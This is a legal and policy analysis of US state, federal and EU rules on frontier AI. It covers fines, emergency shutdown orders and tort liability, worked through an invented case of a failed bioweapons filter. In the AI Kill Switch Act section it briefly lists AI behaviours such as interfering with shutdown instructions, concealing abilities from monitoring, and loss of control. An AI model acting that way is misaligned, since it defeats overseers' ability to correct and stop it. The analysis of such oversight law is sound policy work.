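California and New York both came close to banning outright the release of models that are too dangerous. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required them to have the technical means to shut their models down. Fines would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

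Because the ban covered use as well as release, the state could have argued that it applied to a danger discovered after release. If the ban had covered only release, the company could have replied that it released the model months earlier, when the filter still worked.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener based his new bill, SB 53, on that report and left out the ban.

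New York's ban lasted longer. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated the fines down sharply before signing. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. The ban was dropped when California's text replaced New York's.

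Industry groups objected even to California's narrower bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, as arguing that companies might face liability for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". That is a reasonable objection to a ban on release, because before release a company can only forecast what people will do with its model. It is much weaker once the company's own safety staff have concluded that a model in public use gives meaningful help with a weapon. Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act had a separate rule for that situation. Both relied on a general standard of unreasonable risk, so a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the risk could have broken the same rule as one that knew of the risk and carried on.

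A draft of SB 53 did make that distinction. Amendments from July 2025 set the maximum fine according to what the company knew and how much danger it caused:

| Type of violation in the July 2025 draft | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 |
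| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the reduction of the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among a dozen or so changes made "to address opposition concerns". The final law sets the same $1 million limit for every kind of violation.

The draft's $10 million fine applied only to a company that had already committed a knowing and dangerous violation. For a first offence, the draft had the same $1 million limit as the final law, so the cut matters less for the invented case than it may seem. The larger loss was the draft's scale of penalties, which punished a company that knew of the danger more harshly than one that didn't.

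Two other parts of the July draft, both left out of the final law, would have helped the state learn about a dangerous model. A developer would have had to report when a model first reached a danger threshold the developer had set, even if nobody had been hurt, and to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, again proposes a ban, which would forbid a large developer to use or deploy a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk. The bill would also require a safety plan that would prevent such a risk if carried out, so a developer could not protect itself with vague promises. SB 315, which Pritzker signed, contains neither rule.

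### Enforcement so far

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it said it would rate every new model from one to three on each of four risks: hacking, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of those ratings.

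OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements.

The Midas Project seems to have the better argument on the wording of the law. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and OpenAI promised ratings in its framework that it didn't publish. OpenAI could argue that a missing rating is a minor lapse if it assessed the same risk under another policy. That argument wouldn't help with loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

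If a court agreed and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Because the accusation concerns missing ratings, nobody would need to decide whether Astra was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had already given Astra the Preparedness Framework's highest rating for hacking ability, but SB 53 itself imposes no consequence for that rating.

Only the attorney general, not The Midas Project, can take the case to court. According to the floor analysis, California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out an earlier version of SB 53. OpenAI's framework covers the same four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out, so the missing ratings could also interest the Commission. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine these developers for only four months, which left little time for an investigation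 to lead to a penalty.

### The invented case under each law

The table assumes that the company trained its model with more than 10^26 operations and offers it in all four places. The company earned $600 million between day 0 and day 40.

| Law | Could it apply in December 2026? | What the company may have violated | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | Its own framework, if that promised to restrict the model | $1 million, or $40 million if each day counts separately | State attorney general |
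| New York RAISE Act | No, enforcement starts in January 2027 | Its own framework, on the same condition | $1 million, or $118 million if each day counts separately | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, the framework duty starts on January 1, 2028 | Its own framework, on the same condition | $1 million, or $118 million if each day counts separately | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines since August 2, 2026 | The duty to mitigate systemic risk, whatever its framework promised | $1.2 billion | European Commission |

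## What would the bills before Congress add?

The three state laws give officials no power to take a dangerous model offline. Several bills in Congress would let federal officials issue emergency orders requiring a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a model. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

An order would make a penalty case much simpler. Without one, the government must prove that the company broke a safety rule and, under some rules, that it knew of the danger. After an order, the government need only show that the company received it and kept the model running. The export control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June worked this way.

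But officials can't issue an order until they learn of the danger, and a fine for defying it can't recover the money the company earned before the order arrived. A bill that relied entirely on orders wouldn't penalize the company for running the model during those first days or weeks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, has the largest daily fine among the bills whose amounts are known. It applies to companies that sell access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would require these companies to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The companies would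 also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

If the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's parameters and usage records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

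A company that defies an order could owe up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to report an incident, the limit is $2 million a day. The government could impose either fine without proving that the company knew of the danger, but knowledge could affect the amount. The department must consider how culpable the company was, how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any earlier violations, good-faith efforts to comply and whether the company came forward voluntarily.

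The bill excuses a minor violation or technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This rule could cover a fault that a company finds in its shutdown system, but a company that ignored an order for 30 days would have difficulty arguing that its violation was minor. The department would impose the fines itself after a hearing, which could conflict with the constitutional right to a jury.

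The bill's main weakness for this purpose is its definition of a covered incident, which has four parts:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of its own abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage

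If a chatbot helps a user who asks about a dangerous virus, the incident doesn't clearly fit any of these, because the model has answered the question without resisting or hiding anything. The government could argue that this is a loss of control, because the bill's examples include a system that disobeys its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". A model told to refuse weapons requests has arguably disobeyed if it answers one. But the definition also requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and answering a question doesn't easily fit that description. The argument is weaker still if the model behaved as usual and a separate filter failed to block its answer.

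If an attack then killed 10 people, the department could try to rely on the fourth part. The company would reply that the attacker caused the deaths, and an order issued at that point could only prevent future attacks.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a model's behavior in the company's own evaluation could not justify an order. Lieu introduced the bill after a cyber incident at OpenAI, which may explain why it focuses on misbehavior by AI systems and has so little on misuse by people.

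### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers human misuse much more clearly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, they took seven weeks to develop the bill from part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists the bill as H.R. 9925.

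The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It makes the same exception as SB 53 for help that is publicly available. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must be likely to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

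The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition only the risk has to be present, so a model that gives weapons help today would seem to qualify even if nobody has begun to plan an attack. A company would probably contest that reading, and a court might interpret "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning, that the harm is about to happen.

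The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip that step in an urgent case by explaining why in writing. The provisional order would last no more than 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a 90-day final order, supported by a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew that order with a new finding. The company couldn't challenge an order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

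The Secretary could order the whole model shut down, restrict only particular users or uses, or make a restriction depend on whether a safeguard is working. In the invented case, Commerce could forbid the company to answer biology queries without a working bioweapons filter, and the company could start answering them again once it repaired the filter. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

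Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, whatever the company knew about the danger. A person who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison. The threat of prison would give executives a personal reason to comply, even at a company large enough to treat the fine as a business expense.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls to take Fable 5 offline for that reason. The department would have had to state the preliminary basis for its order, which Secretary Lutnick's letter didn't do. Anthropic would still have had to obey immediately, and might have waited weeks for a court to consider whether the danger justified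 the order.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires before an order

Under the July bill, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue the company for breaking its own safety framework, even without an order. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, a point the state laws leave open to dispute.

As in California, this fine would depend on what the company promised. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the weakest promises, such as a promise only to consider restricting a dangerous model. For developers' civil penalties, the bill explicitly requires knowledge only for false statements in the reports developers publish when they release or substantially modify a model, not for violations of the framework duty.

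The bill would also give the government a way to learn of dangers that a company doesn't disclose. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organization to monitor them. If new information showed that the verifier's earlier approval was no longer valid, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary for a possible order.

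The verifier can demand records, but the bill doesn't expressly require the company to volunteer a worrying memo, and a verifier that doesn't know the memo exists may not ask for it. The company must respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations, though the bill sets no specific fine for failing to carry them out.

### Government standards and approval

Under the bills described so far, the company largely decides how safe its model has to be until the government issues an order. Several other proposals would give that decision to the government.

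Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the earliest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems and would make participation mandatory above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a company couldn't put a system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria.

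Companies that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Officials couldn't reduce the fine to a token amount because the bill sets a minimum, whereas the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills set only maximums. However, the fine may not apply to a danger discovered after release. The statement of purpose in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a program to give Congress test results to guide future oversight. A company that had taken part in the tests and passed could argue that it had complied.

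*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, compares three newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte led the July version with her but isn't formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

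Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That wouldn't address a filter that fails after release, as in the invented case. The power to block dangerous models would be more useful, provided the government could apply it to a model already in use.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

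*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a plan that includes civil penalties, though it gives no amounts, and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs said the aim was to ensure that Americans' safety never depends "on a company's promise".

In the invented case, that would fix the main weakness of SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act. If the government's standard required a working safeguard against biological weapons, the company would be in breach as soon as its filter failed, even if its own framework was vague. Evaluators inside the company might also hear about the failure before the executives read their memo, and then the company couldn't keep it from the government.

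### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies are also trying to influence the wording. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

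The draft could cover the failed filter in the invented case if the risk counted as imminent, because the filter concerns biological weapons. It apparently would not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, unless one of the other two causes applied. The July FRONTIER Act covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

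Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it contained "sensible policies" the company had openly advocated since June.

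Some of this criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER Act. That bill has almost the same threshold for deaths and damage, and it leaves the Secretary of Commerce as the only official who can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's shorter list of dangers is a clearer weakness. The company also has an interest in limiting the government's power, which was used against two of its models in June.

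### Would federal law replace state law?

Congress can preempt state laws, which stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. The July FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave general consumer protection and criminal laws in place.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want a single set of rules for the whole country. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill would preempt state rules only on the functions it covers, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

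The earlier Great American AI Act had a broader preemption clause, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. The July bill preempts fewer kinds of law, but its preemption has no end date.

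It is unclear which parts of the existing state laws would survive. California could argue that its duties aren't "new", since SB 53 took effect before the federal bill. It could also argue that a duty to obey a published framework differs from a duty to disclose one. A developer would reply that Congress meant to replace the whole system.

Losing the state fines would matter little for the conduct in the invented case, because the federal fine for breaking a framework is at least as clear and can be charged for each day. Losing state reporting rules could do more damage. The July bill would stop states from adding a duty to report the "material failure of a safety mitigation", such as a broken bioweapons filter. The bill's own duty to report critical safety incidents covers such a failure only if it has led to harm or to one of a few other events, such as a loss of control. If no attack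 had followed, the company might not have to report the broken filter to anyone.

A coalition including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen opposed this kind of trade in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked the government to set mandatory standards and leave states free to go further. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws. Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said it would let her state, Utah, set its own safeguards.

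### The invented case under each bill

The table compares the bills' terms. A dash means that the published descriptions discussed above don't specify the term.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Knowledge needed for a civil fine | Civil fine | Who acts | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Misconduct by the AI system or loss of control, outside testing | None | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million for other violations | Department of Homeland Security | No preemption clause |
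| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imminent catastrophic risk, or breaking the company's own framework | None for these violations | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order, $1 million for breaking the framework | Commerce issues orders, attorneys general sue | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | — | — | Commerce | Keeps stronger laws |
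| MONITOR Act | Release without approval, or a dangerous model | — | — | Commerce | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Breach of government standards, or serious and immediate danger | — | Civil penalties, amount unspecified | Commerce | Keeps stronger laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | — | — | Commerce | Overrides some |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Failure to comply with mandatory testing | — | At least $1 million a day | Department of Energy runs the tests | — |

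Suppose first that each bill is fully in force and the government has not heard about the failed filter. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would probably owe nothing even if the facts came out later, because no covered incident occurred. If a court accepted the loss-of-control argument, however, the company would be about 25 days late in reporting the incident by day 40 and could owe about $50 million. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it could owe up to $40 million, but only if it had broken a promise in its framework. Under the SAFE AI Act, it could face penalties even without such a promise if the government's standards required the filter.

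Suppose the verifier under the July FRONTIER Act asks for the safety team's memos on day 6 and refers the matter to the Secretary on day 8. On day 10 the Secretary orders the company to suspend the model. If the company keeps the model running until it repairs the filter on day 40, it violates the order for 30 days and could owe $300 million. The model would earn $450 million in those 30 days, $150 million more than the fine. The threat of prison would probably do more than the fine to make executives obey.

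If the order blocked only biology queries, the company could obey it and keep most of its customers, so it would gain much less than $15 million a day by refusing. A fine of $10 million a day might then be enough to make it comply.

The Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for the same 30 days would be $600 million, more than the model earned. But the Department of Homeland Security would first have to show that a covered incident had occurred, and it probably couldn't on these facts.

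### Prospects

Congress has considered many AI bills but moved slowly on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. A kill switch has some Republican support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed one in October for models that "go rogue". Lieu's bill addresses the same kind of danger and leaves open what to do about a model that obediently helps a terrorist.

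Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that lawmakers are already planning for the new Congress that convenes in January 2027, when Democrats take control. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, possibly with different penalties. If Congress passed the current draft of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of these bills, in January, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other rules wouldn't start until mid-2028.

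## What would the company owe the victims of an attack?

In a variant of the invented case, an attacker uses the model on day 30, with the safeguard still broken, to make a biological weapon and kills 40 people. Any fine would go to the state, so the victims' families would have to sue under tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Suppose a court values the loss at $10 million per death, or $400 million in total.

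The memo that executives read on day 3 would be the families' best evidence that the company acted unreasonably. It would be much weaker evidence that the 40 people would have lived if the company had restricted the model. US courts also haven't settled whether an AI company owes any duty to the people its users attack.

### A negligence suit

The most common claim would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The families would have to win at every step.

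| Step | What the families must show | How much the memo helps |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take care not to endanger people its users might attack | Somewhat |
| Breach | A reasonable company would have acted differently | A great deal |
| Causation | Without the model's help, the victims would probably have lived | Little, unless staff also measured uplift |
| Intervening crime | The attacker's own choice doesn't excuse the company | A great deal |
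| Damages | The size of the loss | Not at all, except for punitive damages |

People generally have no legal duty to prevent a stranger's crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone, but an AI company would deny having that kind of relationship with its users. The victims' families could reply that the company breached the duty not to create foreseeable dangers by running the model that helped the attacker, rather than merely failing to prevent the attack.

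A court might decide whether the company breached its duty by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that blocking biology queries would have cost $1 million a day, or $27 million between day 3 and day 30, and that the company should have expected an attack to cause $400 million in harm. Failing to block the queries was then negligent if the chance of an attack in that period was above about 7%. Shutting the whole model down would have cost $405 million, more than the harm. But a biological weapon could kill far more than 40 people. If the company should have expected an attack to cause $100 billion in harm, about a 0.4% chance of one would have justified even a full shutdown.

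Causation is harder to prove, because the attacker might have succeeded without the model. Suppose the safety staff had run an uplift test in which 30% of people with the model completed a stand-in task, against 10% of people with only the internet. If real attacks worked the same way, two thirds of the attackers who succeeded with the model would have failed without it. That is more than half, so the families could argue that the model probably made the difference. Some courts apply this standard in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where a claimant must show that exposure at least doubled the risk. If the success rates were 15% and 10%, the families would lose on those figures alone, even though the model had raised the chance of success by half. The attacker's chat logs might then decide the case, for example by showing that he had been stuck for months until the model solved his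 problem.

The company would also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the deaths. Fertilizer makers won with this argument after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing (*Port Authority v. Arcadian*, 1999) and the Oklahoma City bombing (*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, 1998). The courts considered the bombers' misuse of ordinary fertilizer too hard to foresee. But in 2003 a federal judge let families of September 11 victims continue their suits against airlines and Boeing, because a hijacker crashing a plane was a foreseeable result of poor security. If a company's own staff had warned that its model gave meaningful help with a biological weapon, its position seems closer to that of the airlines. Kierans and colleagues point to a similar rule for nuclear power, under which operators with inadequate security stay liable for harm that outsiders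 cause.

Even a company that loses in court may not have to pay the full $400 million. Many states let a jury divide fault between defendants. In California, a negligent company can owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as a parent's lost income, but only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as the loss of companionship. The jury might assign most of the fault to the attacker, who probably can't pay.

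### Defective products and warnings after sale

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. The families could easily describe a failed bioweapons filter as a defect, but in most states the law covers products and not services. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to National Law Review, whose commentator thinks that description would be decisive if a judge accepted it.

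Timing is another problem, because courts usually judge a product as it was when the manufacturer sold it, and this filter worked at launch. If the model is hosted, the families can make a strong argument that the company never handed it over, and that on day 30 it gave the attacker a new answer from a system it knew was broken. The argument is much weaker for an open-weight model that someone downloaded a year earlier.

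Many states also require a manufacturer to warn people about a danger it discovers after sale, if a reasonable company would do so. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, the duty depends on whether the risk is substantial, whether the company can identify the people to warn, whether they already know of the danger and whether they could act on a warning. A carmaker can write to its customers about faulty brakes, but an AI company wouldn't protect anyone by warning the attacker, and nobody can identify the victims in advance. A warning to the police or a regulator would be more useful, but the product rule doesn't clearly require one. The *Restatement* also recognizes no general duty to recall a product unless the government orders it.

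### Section 230, free speech and *Taamneh*

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It would cover a forum where a user posted instructions for a weapon. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer can't easily claim that someone else provided them. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that many early suits over conversational AI rely on theories that avoid Section 230. Claimants have done the same with social media companies, suing over the design of an app instead of its content. In one of two verdicts against Meta in March 2026, a jury awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that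 Meta expects to overturn such rulings on appeal.

The First Amendment protects a great deal of dangerous speech, including most books about weapons, but that protection can weaken when a publisher knows criminals will use its work. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue. The AI company knew that criminals could use its model but surely didn't want them to, so the precedent only partly supports a suit by the families of an attack's victims.

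The company's best precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding the group, which the companies knew was using their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the platforms had given the terrorists the same service as everyone else and had no special connection to the attack. An AI company could make the same argument about an attacker it had never heard of.

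But *Taamneh* concerned a federal law on helping terrorists, and it doesn't bar claims for negligence or defective products. The Court also said a seller might be liable for supplying a terrorist group with "such dangerous wares" that an attack was foreseeable. A model that helps make biological weapons might count as such a product, although the company would have to know more about its customer than the company in the invented case did.

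### The chatbot suits of 2025 and 2026

The most useful ruling so far came in a suit that Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit proceed. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that she treated the Character.AI app as a product insofar as the harm came from its design and not from the ideas its characters expressed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to show "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism), but left open whether they might show it later.

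Conway also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google's reports had found the underlying model defective and that its employees had studied the dangers to users. Conway reasoned that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. The families in the invented case could use the safety memo in much the same way. The ruling offers limited support, though, because Conway was only deciding whether the suit could continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before anyone tested the allegations at trial.

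The suits over violence against other people have not got as far. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court. Her claims, as Rinkerman describes them, include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who can't be trusted with it. She says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, helped him choose weapons and told him when the campus would be busiest. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

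Families of the people shot at Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026. Students, teachers and others who were there filed thirty more in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Moving them there could greatly reduce what the company might owe, because Canada's Supreme Court limits damages for pain and suffering and Canadian courts award punitive damages much less often.

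In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI also denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn. According to OpenAI's account of the chats, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and her use fell by over 90% after she complained about newer versions. These figures are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care and whether ChatGPT made any difference, but they don't settle either question, because even one useful answer could matter more than the many refusals.

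Four days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted chats sealed, but allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. She has not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

In both sets of cases, OpenAI can argue that it couldn't foresee what one user would do, although it had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account months before the shooting. That argument would be less convincing in the hypothetical case, where the company knew its model was dangerous no matter who used it.

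### Punitive damages

To win punitive damages on top of compensation in California, the families would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A senior manager must also have known of the conduct, authorized it or approved it afterwards. For punitive damages, the company's knowledge would probably date from day 3, not day 0.

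Rinkerman lists conduct that has led to punitive damages in product cases, including knowingly selling a dangerous product without warning anyone and skipping safety studies despite knowing of an increased risk. Leaving biology queries open for 27 days to protect revenue fits the first description well.

Florida, for example, normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, but raises the limit to four times if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its managers actually knew how dangerous the conduct was. For the families in the invented case, that would raise the maximum punitive award from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

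The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), Alabama's courts awarded $2 million in punitive damages to a buyer who discovered that BMW had repainted his new car, which reduced its value by about $4,000. The Supreme Court struck down the award and told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the state imposes for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and that when compensation is large, an equal amount may be the most a court can add. The families might therefore get no more than another $400 million.

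The comparison with civil penalties could also help the company. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the company could argue that the state doesn't think this conduct warrants hundreds of millions of dollars. A federal fine of $10 million a day would weaken that argument.

Insurance might not cover punitive damages. California and New York forbid insurers to pay them for a company's own misconduct, because the insurer would then bear the punishment instead of the company. Many other states allow insurers to pay.

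### Weil's proposal for smaller cases

A catastrophe could cause more damage than a company and its insurers can pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards won't make the company take the whole risk seriously. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the developer ran at the same time.

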